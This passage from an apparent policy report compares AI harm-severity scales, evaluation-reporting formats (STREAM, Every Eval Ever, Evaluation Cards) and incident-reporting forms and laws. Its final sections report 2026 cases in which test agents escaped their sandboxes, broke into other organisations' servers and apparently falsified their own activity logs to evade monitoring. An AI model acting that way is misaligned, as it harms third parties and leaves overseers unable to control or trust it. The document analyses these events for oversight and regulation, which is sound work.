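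Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the flowchart would fail. The team also chose the cases, designed the criteria and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have decided differently. The evidence for the particular flaws is stronger, since anyone can check that psychological harm is hard to rate on a scale that doesn't describe it.

### One scale or several

A single scale for all harms would let a regulator with ten investigators decide whether a data leak or a faulty medical chatbot should take priority. Even if the regulator refuses to compare the two harms, it still has to decide where to send its investigators. Saeri and colleagues needed a single scale to rank 24 very different risks, and an escalation rule with a single threshold requires one too.

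The same level may not represent equal severity across different types of harm. Mylius declines to equate level 3 for privacy with level 3 for physical harm. Saeri and colleagues combined the types by telling experts to use the highest level that applied, but they concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths at the same level. Their scale also had no column for harm to AI systems themselves, so experts who rated that risk had to adapt the human rights column. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low ratings for that risk as a sign that it is unimportant. A common scale also tends to favour harms that are easy to count. Gomez and colleagues note that property damage and casualties fit numerical thresholds better than harms that are spread out or build up slowly.

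Separate scales avoid these comparisons and let specialists write precise definitions, but they can be too narrow. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now has a level for psychological harm, but it still rates each incident individually and so leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. Separate ratings also can't show that a case rated level 3 in four categories may be worse than one rated level 4 in a single category.

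It seems best to record each harm on its own scale, together with the underlying facts, such as two deaths or $3 million in losses, and to put any common rating in a separate field with its own version number. The regulator can then use the common rating to assign investigators. Someone who thinks it undervalues privacy can recalculate it from the facts without rereading the original reports.

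## Formats for reporting evaluation results

The two main types of reporting format for evaluations are checklists and machine-readable records. A checklist sets out what a written report must explain, and people write and check the answers themselves. A machine-readable record stores each fact in a named field, so software can fill, check and compare thousands of records at once. If a firm tested a hospital's chatbot for safety, a checklist would require the firm to explain what "safe" meant and who judged the chatbot's answers. A record would store the score, such as 0.84, in one field and the temperature setting in another.

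### The STREAM checklist

STREAM, the checklist for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Criteria | What a report has to explain, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which capability the test measures and who might misuse it |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format and how the graders worked |
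| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards and the effort to draw out its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | The average or best score, its uncertainty and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why nobody tested them |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The overall conclusion and what evidence would overturn it |

McCaslin and colleagues began with an earlier checklist for analysing such reports. Three of them extended it separately. The team then merged the three versions and asked 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society for comments. Five people used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the team reworded criteria in response to their feedback.

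Each STREAM criterion has a minimum and a "full credit" level. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum, one point for meeting both and nothing otherwise. The criterion on uncertainty is easy to apply to a medical chatbot, although STREAM doesn't cover them. A firm that reported only that 84% of answers were safe would get nothing. It would get half a point if it added a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 88%, and the full point if it also stated that it ran the test once.

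STREAM also requires a developer to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the score thresholds, justify them and disclose whether it chose them before the test. Readers need to know the timing because a developer that had already seen the score could pick a threshold that made the model look safe. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it can, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory.

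Only information in the model report counts towards the grade, so a developer gets no credit for human expert scores that a benchmark's creators published if the report leaves them out. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. This rule makes grading simpler, but it also means that a low grade doesn't prove the information is secret.

Some details of an evaluation could help an attacker or reveal a company's proprietary methods. A developer may black out the name of a pathogen in a sample question, for instance, as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. If the developer has to leave out details completely, such as ways around the model's safeguards, it can give them to an independent body like a government AI security institute and include a statement from that body in the report. The developer then loses no points for the omission. The wording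 of the statement matters, because a statement that an institute received the prompts is much weaker than one that it read them and thought them adequate.

### Grading three model reports

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in spring 2025, before STREAM. For most tests, two analysts graded the reporting independently. The whole team then discussed the analysts' disagreements, voted on the few that remained, and invited the three companies to object.

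They counted 23 criteria, probably because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as the separate questions for human and automatic graders. Of the 23, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including 8 that at least one report fully met. No report met the other 7.

The figure of 16 overstates the quality of reporting because it combines the best example of each criterion from any test in any report. No single test met close to that many criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

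The companies also left out different things. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues took expert scores from other publications and added them to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three it was plausibly within the margin of error. Readers of the original chart could see only that it did better than earlier Gemini models. (Reed and colleagues disclose that the experts took the harder format of the virology test, which flatters Gemini.)

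Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, a detailed account of elicitation and a concrete statement of what would prove the conclusions wrong. Anthropic's report, for example, gave results for a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't show any of the questions. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, and those abilities have very different implications for risk.

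These grades involve some judgement, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge, and all three had helped to write STREAM. They chose reports among the most detailed available, and some other companies had published too little to grade. The industry as a whole was therefore probably doing worse than the companies they graded.

### How Every Eval Ever stores a result

Several people had to do a lot of reading to grade three reports this way. Software can instead process results recorded in Every Eval Ever, the shared schema for evaluation results. Each record describes one run of a test and has up to five blocks. The table shows these blocks filled in for the agent that updates patients' medicine lists.

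| Block | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who published the result, their relationship to the developer, and whether it came from a test run or a document | Testing firm; third party; test run |
| Model | The model's identifier and how testers reached it | Medley 3; developer's hosted service |
| Settings | Temperature, token limit, prompt and tools | 1.0; 64,000 tokens; attached prompt; three tools |
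| Results | Benchmark, metric, direction, score and uncertainty | WardTasks 2.1.0; success rate; higher is better; 0.70 |
| Individual items | Prompts, outputs, tool calls and scores, in a companion file | 360 transcripts |

About 150 researchers gave Batzner and colleagues feedback on the schema's design. A field got its own place in the schema if someone already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and the team expected others to be able to supply it. Anything else could go into a general space for additional details.

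Most people who run tests would not retype their results into a new form, so the project supplies converters, which are programs that read a harness's output and write a record. It has converters for HELM, EleutherAI's program and Inspect AI, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute. HELM stores a run's settings in one file, its prompts and outputs in another, and its scores in others, and the converter combines them. Volunteers have written more converters for public leaderboards. These converters mostly keep whatever the leaderboard displays.

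Converters save work, but they can also replace missing data with false values. If EleutherAI's program saved no numeric score for an item, the converter enters a score of 0 and marks the answer as wrong. Anyone who later studied the model's mistakes would then count items that nobody had scored. If HELM's files contain no request times, the converter enters the date someone retrieved the result as the test date. Leaving the field blank would be better in both cases.

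Before a record enters the database, software checks that the required fields are there, that each value has the right type and that any companion file exists. It also warns about likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission. These checks catch a temperature entered as "high" instead of a number, but not one entered as 0.7 when the tester used 1.0.

Nobody may edit a record after the maintainers accept it, because a change could invalidate analyses that relied on it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a short reason. These correction rules were a proposal when Batzner and colleagues described them, since nobody had yet disputed a record.

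The maintainers also don't choose between conflicting results if both are valid. The database can hold both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, each with the name of its harness. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had used an outdated harness, the maintainers would mark the record as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new one. This preserves the evidence, but analysts have to check for these marks and decide which records to leave out.

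### What partial records contain

Every Eval Ever requires each record to include the source, the model, the harness, the benchmark, the score and whether lower scores are better. A record can be valid without a temperature, a prompt or the date of the test.

Most past results lack some of these details, so a stricter schema would exclude them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning every test in the database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with a more expensive one. The estimate is rough because they assume that every benchmark has 1,000 short questions and leave out the much higher cost of testing agents.

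This openness leaves many fields empty. The table shows how often records contain each fact, with all 31 source formats weighted equally.

| Field | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark or its source | 96% |
| Service that ran the model (inference platform) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum number of tokens | 23% |
| Model's size | 3% |
| Model's licence | 3% |

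An empty field can also mean several things, and so can the entry "unknown". About 81% of runs have no entry for the service that ran the model, and another 18% have "unknown". When testers write "unknown", it means the information was unavailable even to them, but when a volunteer writes it after copying a leaderboard, it means only that the volunteer didn't find the information there.

### Evaluation Cards and the path to a score

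Evaluation Cards works out which Every Eval Ever records concern the same model and the same test, a task Every Eval Ever leaves to its users. Reuel and colleagues combined the records with facts about models, such as release dates, and with benchmark descriptions that a language model compiled from papers and data repositories. Their software then matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

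A leaderboard typically gives a model, a benchmark and a score. For example, a reader may see that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a name that covers several related tests of mathematics. Evaluation Cards replaces the benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels that shows which test the score comes from.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
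| Composite | A named collection that includes the benchmark, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | A particular dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Without the path, a reader might compare this score with one for all of MATH-500 or for another test in the family. The path also lets Evaluation Cards attach warnings to a particular score instead of a whole benchmark. Evaluation Cards calculates four signals.

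| Signal | What readers want to know | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else run the test again? | Flags a result that lacks the temperature or the token limit, or, for agents, the harness, the test plan or the limits on the run |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | Averages how fully the record fills 28 fields |
| Provenance | Who reported the score? | Labels the source as the developer, an independent party or both together, and lists risks associated with the benchmark |
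| Comparability | Do different reports agree? | Flags differences of more than 5% of the metric's range between setups or between reporting parties |

Readers can choose between a research view, which lists the missing fields, and a plain-language summary. When a result fails the reproducibility check, the summary includes a warning that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. This can be misleading, because for ordinary tests the check covers only the temperature and the token limit. A tester who published the full prompt but left out the temperature would get the same warning.

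### Missing from the record, or never published?

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of these (52%) their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range.

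They conclude that these gaps come from public reporting and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is true only if the converters copy everything in the sources, and there is good evidence that they don't. The converter for the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard keeps each agent's accuracy, its standard error and some facts about the agent and the model, but not the computing resources that Terminal-Bench recommends for its tasks. The audit found that test plans and limits were missing from every agent result. Some testers do publish their limits, so this suggests that the pipeline doesn't collect these fields.

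The record did not include the reason for the empty answers that gave Pythia its official score of zero, but HELM's own files did. Batzner and colleagues found in those files that the model had produced text, but that each answer began with a line break. The harness was set to stop at a line break, so it deleted the whole answer. HELM's files and code also indicated which company's service had run the model, which the record did not.

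The audit's comparison of developers with independent testers has a similar weakness. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic reproducibility fields, while the independent testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Developers may disclose less, or their records may omit settings that they did disclose. A converter can copy the temperature from a harness's log automatically, but a developer's score may come from a table in an announcement, with the settings in a footnote or an appendix. Finding out which explanation is right would require checking the original documents for the missing facts in a random sample of the flagged results.

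The reproducibility flag is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. EleutherAI's program generated no text when it ran MMLU, so temperature did not affect the score, but a record that omitted the temperature would still be flagged. For ordinary tests, the flag ignores the prompt and the harness, although differences in these caused the 15-point gap between LLaMA 65B's scores. Two records of those scores could both pass the check, and a reader would still not know why the scores differed.

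The completeness figure mostly shows how many benchmarks have a machine-written description. Only 211 of the 635 have one, so the median falls among those without. A benchmark with 3 of the 28 fields filled is 10.7% complete. Among benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and those without were 11%. Many of the benchmarks without a description may have detailed papers that the software has not yet processed.

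The disagreements between organisations are harder to dismiss because they concern published scores. But 52% is probably not a good estimate of how often two testers would disagree, because organisations may be more likely to publish a second score when they doubt the first. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, and on a test with 30 questions, a difference of two answers exceeds it. The software also makes matching errors. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names, it had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks.

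Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while another organisation reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure for disagreement, 7.2%, and describe the two as equivalent. The lower figure has a different denominator, the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party. In most of these pairs, the parties probably didn't report the same metric, so there was nothing to compare.

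The audit shows that people who rely on these databases usually can't check or repeat a result from the record alone, but it doesn't show how much testers fail to publish. STREAM's graders have better evidence of that because they read the original reports, and they also found that no developer described its elicitation adequately. But they looked at only three reports and one kind of test. For now, it seems likely that the gaps in public reporting are large, but smaller than 96.5% suggests.

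The database may improve as people fill in what the converters missed. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind Evaluation Cards, invites anyone to report a wrong or missing number and supply a source, and it keeps a version history of the corrections.

### Other formats and official guidance

Several other formats cover some of the same information. Audit Cards, proposed by Staufer and others in 2025, focuses on the circumstances of a test. According to McCaslin and colleagues, it includes the computing resources and data the testers had, and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. These details would be useful in a report on the hospital's chatbot, since a firm with two days and no access to the chatbot's instructions could easily miss a problem. Eval Factsheets, also from 2025, is a structured form for documenting an evaluation. Reuel and colleagues classify both as partial reporting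 frameworks that don't store data from individual runs.

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, covers more of the process. Unlike STREAM, it is mainly about how to carry out a test. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI systems, and it applies to agents as well as language models. In July 2026, NIST also published a first draft of templates for public documents about AI models and datasets, according to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026). A developer could eventually use NIST's guidance to run a test and its templates to describe the model, but would still need something like STREAM to explain what the result implies about a particular danger.

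Under the Canadian guide from ISED, evaluators should first state why they ran the test and which uses of the system it is meant to inform. Every Eval Ever has no required field for either. Its record of the 84% score could be valid without showing that the firm had tested the chatbot for use by patients rather than pharmacists, who would be more likely to notice a wrong dose.

### What the law requires developers to publish

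The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter has to send the EU's AI Office a detailed model report, including the results of its evaluations. It must also publish a summary, with a high-level description of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published.

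California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, imposes duties directly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one, it must publish a report that summarises:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk;
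- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved.

The company may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. It must then describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Neither the EU text nor California's SB 53 lists the fields that the public version must contain. A company could probably satisfy SB 53 with a clear summary that left out the number of questions, the confidence interval and the prompt, but the same summary would do badly under STREAM. When details are kept secret, the EU relies on a regulator that sees the detailed report, California relies on the company's duty to keep the full version, and STREAM relies on a public statement from an independent body.

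### Should fields be compulsory?

Reuel and colleagues argue for permissive schemas, in which testers may leave fields empty. Long forms duplicate work that developers have already done for their model reports, and few people have filled them in. A partial record is still useful because readers can compare it with others and see what is missing. Evaluation Cards leaves out most decisions that testers make before or during a test, such as pilot runs, because these rarely appear in published documents. Reuel and colleagues give no grades, partly because a company could present a high completeness score as proof that its tests were good.

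A permissive schema also allows past results to be included when some details are missing. If Every Eval Ever had required every record to include a temperature, it would have excluded most of its records, and Batzner and colleagues could not have measured how often the temperature was missing.

The main argument for required fields is that testers can leave optional ones empty without consequence. A developer can omit an embarrassing detail, and readers can't distinguish that gap from the thousands left for innocent reasons. Leaving rarely published decisions out of a format also tends to preserve existing habits, including bad ones. STREAM asks whether a developer chose its thresholds before it saw the results, because readers can't work this out from the score.

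Making a field compulsory doesn't guarantee useful information. Every Eval Ever requires the harness version but accepts "unknown". One of its records, for a test of GPT-4o with Stanford's HELM suite, lists the version that way. A stricter rule might be worse, because a volunteer who had to enter a number might guess.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the rules depend on who is filling in the record. A volunteer who copies an old leaderboard can't know the sampling temperature, so a compulsory field would only produce guesses or exclude the result. A testing firm that has just run the chatbot knows the temperature or can say why it doesn't, so it is reasonable to require the firm to answer every question and to accept "not done", "the provider does not disclose this" or "shared with the security institute" as answers.

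STREAM already works this way in places. A developer that didn't try other test conditions can get full credit if it says so and explains why. Every Eval Ever could apply a similar rule without changing most of its schema, because each record already shows whether the result came from a test run or from a document. The validator could require an answer in every important field for new test runs and keep accepting partial records for results copied from elsewhere. Testers might respond by submitting fewer results, so the maintainers should try the rule on a few benchmarks first.

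## Forms for reporting AI incidents

Incident reports are usually split into stages so that an organisation can report what happened before it knows why. For example, the day after an overdose, a hospital may know that its chatbot gave a patient twice the right dose of a blood thinner, but not what caused the error. Reporting immediately means leaving some fields blank, but if the hospital waits for its engineers' explanation, other hospitals may go on using the same faulty version.

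### From first notice to final report

In the template that Sidhu and colleagues proposed in July 2026, the hospital marks its first submission as an initial report, and the receiving body gives it an ID number. Later submissions, marked "follow-up" or "final", carry the same number, so nobody mistakes them for new incidents. The initial report needs only what the hospital can reasonably know in the first days: the system involved, how patients used it, the type of harm, roughly how many people were affected and what might have caused the harm. For dates and numbers, the hospital ticks "known", "estimated" or "unknown".

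The template also has one box for describing what the chatbot did and a later box for suspected factors. Reporters are instructed to leave causes out of the description. For example, "It gave a dose of 10 mg when the patient's chart listed 5 mg" goes in the description, and "It misread the table of doses" goes under suspected factors. If the engineers' first theory turns out to be wrong, they can replace it without changing the description.

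Editors at the AI Incident Database review each submission before adding it, but they mostly have to rely on public information. A regulator that receives an incident report can usually demand documents as well.

Forms for reporting incidents are vague about when an incident ends. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but doesn't define them. If an error in a table led to a patient's overdose, the end date could be the day engineers corrected the table or the day the patient went home. Sidhu and colleagues chose the day the system returned to normal, which is clear but leaves out harm that continues after the fault is fixed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that after a developer notifies a government agency of an incident, the agency should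 help to change the developer's safety and security procedures. The case would then presumably stay open longer, until those changes were in place.

### How the purpose determines the fields

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning first among the aims of incident reporting. If a hospital's chatbot gives wrong doses, an authority that wants to warn other hospitals needs to know which chatbot it is, whether it is still running and whom to call. The authority can collect details of the model's architecture later.

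An investigator needs much more, including the conversation, the exact version of the chatbot, recent changes to it and the names of the people who approved them. The hospital may not have all of this, and some of it may emerge only when someone investigates. Georgetown's CSET therefore recommends an independent investigative agency as well as a mandatory form.

To find patterns across thousands of incident reports, researchers need each report to record the same few facts in the same categories. They might then find that models without a certain safeguard cause an unusually large share of the harm. Free text is slow to search for such patterns, so Sidhu and colleagues want every report to be exportable in a machine-readable format that others can later extend with finer categories.

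A form that served all these readers would take so long to complete that the warning would come late. Sidhu and colleagues think existing forms differ partly because their designers disagree about what reports are for.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues designed the OECD's framework so that anyone in any country could report an incident. They took 88 candidate criteria from the AI Incident Database and three OECD sources: its scheme for classifying AI systems, its product recall portal and its incident monitor. They kept 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four sources and added 19 for important details that those 10 did not cover.

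| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory | Example of a criterion they kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | 5 | Description of the incident |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | 2 | Type of harm |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | 0 | Groups affected |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | 0 | Industry |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | 0 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | 0 | Link to the model |
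| Task and output | 5 | 2 | 0 | Level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | 0 | Steps to reproduce the incident |

The seven mandatory criteria are the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The system's name and version, the date, the country, and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. A woman could therefore submit a valid report, with a screenshot, that a medical chatbot told her father to take a dangerous dose, without naming the chatbot or saying when and where it happened.

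Such a report could still alert someone to the problem, but it would be nearly useless for comparison. An analyst couldn't assign it to a year or a country, or tell whether the overdose happened before or after a software update meant to prevent it. If the hospital reported the same overdose, an editor might not realise the two reports described one event. Without steps to reproduce the wrong answer, other hospitals would have to guess how to check their own chatbots.

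It is odd that the country, the industry and the groups affected are optional, because they are among the 10 criteria that most of the existing systems already used. Perset and colleagues made few criteria mandatory to make reporting easier, and they suggest that others who build reporting forms could require more. But if France also required the date and Japan also required the version, an analyst who combined their reports could still expect only the original seven mandatory criteria in every report.

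As with new evaluation records, the form should probably require an answer for the date, the country and the system but accept "unknown", so that the daughter could still submit her report.

To describe how the system relates to the incident, reporters can choose several options from a list and add an explanation. One option, "overreliance and intentional misuse", covers both a patient who trusts a wrong dose from a chatbot and a criminal who uses one to plan a poisoning. Anyone who counted the responses without reading the explanations would treat these as the same kind of incident.

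### How other schemas compare

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for CSET, lists key components for mandatory reporting. They include the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues note that the list covers technical documents, such as model cards and datasheets, in more detail than the OECD's framework. It also covers the harm in more detail, including whether anyone can remedy it and how often it occurs. The list is deliberately general, so a regulator that adopted it would still have to write the questions and answer options, many of which the OECD's framework already supplies.

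Agarwal and Nene proposed a schema with 30 fields, 4 of which hold non-public details about the submitter and sources. They checked which of the other 26 fields the two main public databases had in September 2024. The AI Incident Database had 7 and AIAAIC had 18, but they shared only 5: an ID number, a title, a date, the developer and the deployer (the organisation that put the system into use).

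The AI Incident Database's basic record is short because outside groups add details through their own taxonomies. The OECD counts 70 criteria in CSET's taxonomy alone. But Sidhu and colleagues report that no taxonomy covers the whole database, so analysts have detailed data for only some incidents.

The table compares the main fields. "Required" appears only for the two forms that separate required fields from optional ones.

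| | OECD | Agarwal and Nene | AI Incident Database (basic record) | AIAAIC | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Date of first known occurrence | Date | Date | Date | Start, detection and end dates (required) |
| System | Name and version; developer or deployer; task; autonomy | Name, version, technology and purpose; developer; deployer | Developer; deployer | Name, technology and purpose; developer; deployer | Name, version and intended use (required); actual use; safeguards |
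| Cause | System's relation to the incident (required); role of the training data or model | Root causes and contributing factors | None | None | Suspected factors (required) |
| Harm | Type (required); groups affected | Eight types; parties affected | Parties harmed or nearly harmed | Types, visible only to premium members | Types and parties affected (required) |
| Severity | Level (required); deaths, injuries and losses | Level | None | None | Numbers affected; economic damage |
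| Evidence | Supporting material (required); steps to reproduce | Links and news sources | Linked reports of the event | Links | Whether dates and figures are known or estimated |

The forms also differ in how early they try to establish the cause. The OECD and CSET provide detailed categories from the start. The European Commission's form asks two open questions, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the root cause to the final report. Categories are easier to compare, but a reporter who has to choose one on the first day may choose wrongly. An open question invites vague answers like "technical fault". Sidhu and colleagues combine a written explanation with a list of factors to tick, including "unknown". This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the reporter corrects the answer later.

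### When the law requires a report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act concerns companies that provide high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers sensitive uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure. They must report a "serious incident", in which a system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
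- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadline for reporting is 2 days for the disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else. If the hospital's chatbot counted as high-risk, its provider would have 15 days to report the overdose, or 10 if the patient had died. It would not have to report a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught, because the definition covers only harm that occurred.

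The European Commission published draft guidance and a template for AI incident reports in September 2025, giving August 2026 as the start date for reporting. The EU has since amended the AI Act through a regulation of 8 July 2026, so companies should take the date from the amended Act rather than the Commission's earlier notice. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* still listed the guidance among the Commission's work for 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared yet.

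The Commission has published a separate template for serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Sidhu and colleagues cite this template as the source of the questions about causes and of fields such as the serial or batch number and the firmware version. Those fields suit a medical device better than a model that millions of people use over the internet, so they may come from the template for high-risk systems instead. The form's questions about who was harmed focus on users, which could be a serious gap because general-purpose models can also harm people who have never used them.

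California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
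- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a risk is catastrophic if it would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The overdose is far below this threshold.

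The state's form is much shorter than the OECD's. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can use it too. The law includes the date, which the OECD left optional, but doesn't list the model's version or the type of harm. The OECD's framework has no field for internal use, although a developer may use a model for months before releasing it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* adds that large developers must send the agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

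New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version of the act required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer can therefore apply the same test in both states, but any gap in California's definition also exists in New York's.

### Would the 2026 test escapes count?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking abilities. Both companies had turned off or reduced safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic found three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. Neither company reported any deaths or injuries.

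The broad definitions cover these events easily. The AI Incident Database counts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, and Dixon and Frase also include near misses. The OECD's definition covers harm from the development of an AI system as well as its use, so harm caused by agents still under test counts. The agents' intrusions could count as harm to property. If the agents had reached the internet but affected nobody, the OECD would probably call the event a hazard.

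The OECD's incident monitor has at least two entries for Anthropic's disclosure, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (July 2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (September 2026). Anthropic counted three incidents, one for each organisation, although they involved six test runs and all stemmed from the same misunderstanding about internet access.

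Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local. Three of the four categories of reportable incident in the state's AI law require death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

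It is unclear whether the exclusion applies, because it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception and OpenAI's test measured hacking. An independent report by the research organisation METR, published about two weeks after the hearing, found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks like an attempt to deceive the developer's monitoring. To count under the fourth category, the deception would also have to materially increase catastrophic risk, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it did. The agency later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. New York's definition would presumably lead to the same result.

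The EU hasn't settled its position. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, so it fits these events poorly: a general-purpose model in an internal test isn't obviously one. The Commission is examining the events under the rules for general-purpose models and sent both companies requests for information in October. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers events during tests. Others told Bloomberg that the events could still count as a failure to assess risks. A ruling on that might not settle whether the companies had to file an incident report.

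### What the public accounts recorded

Since California didn't require a report, most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own announcements, from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked, and from reviewers OpenAI chose to admit. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July and updated it on 28 and 29 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) followed on 26 August with a full technical report. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July. The table sorts the contents of these publications into the same six groups of fields. Some figures from OpenAI's technical report are given as they appear in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

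| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Unintended internet access from 26 May; Hugging Face intrusion in mid-July; security alert on 19 July; disclosure on 21 July | Earliest incident in April; review began on 23 July and found all three by the next day; organisations notified from 27 July |
| System | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed internal research model, with reduced safeguards | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model, without the usual misuse filters and monitoring |
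| Cause | Behaviour that training had reinforced, very difficult tasks and insufficient safeguards | Misunderstanding with a testing partner about internet access; too little checking and monitoring |
| Harm | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Agents obtained credentials and, in the worst case, reached several hundred rows of production data |
| Severity | "Unprecedented cyber incident"; "warning shot" | Worst of the three impacts identified |
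| Evidence | Technical report, extracts from the agents' reasoning and an outside review | 141,006 test runs reviewed; one edited transcript promised; outside review under discussion |

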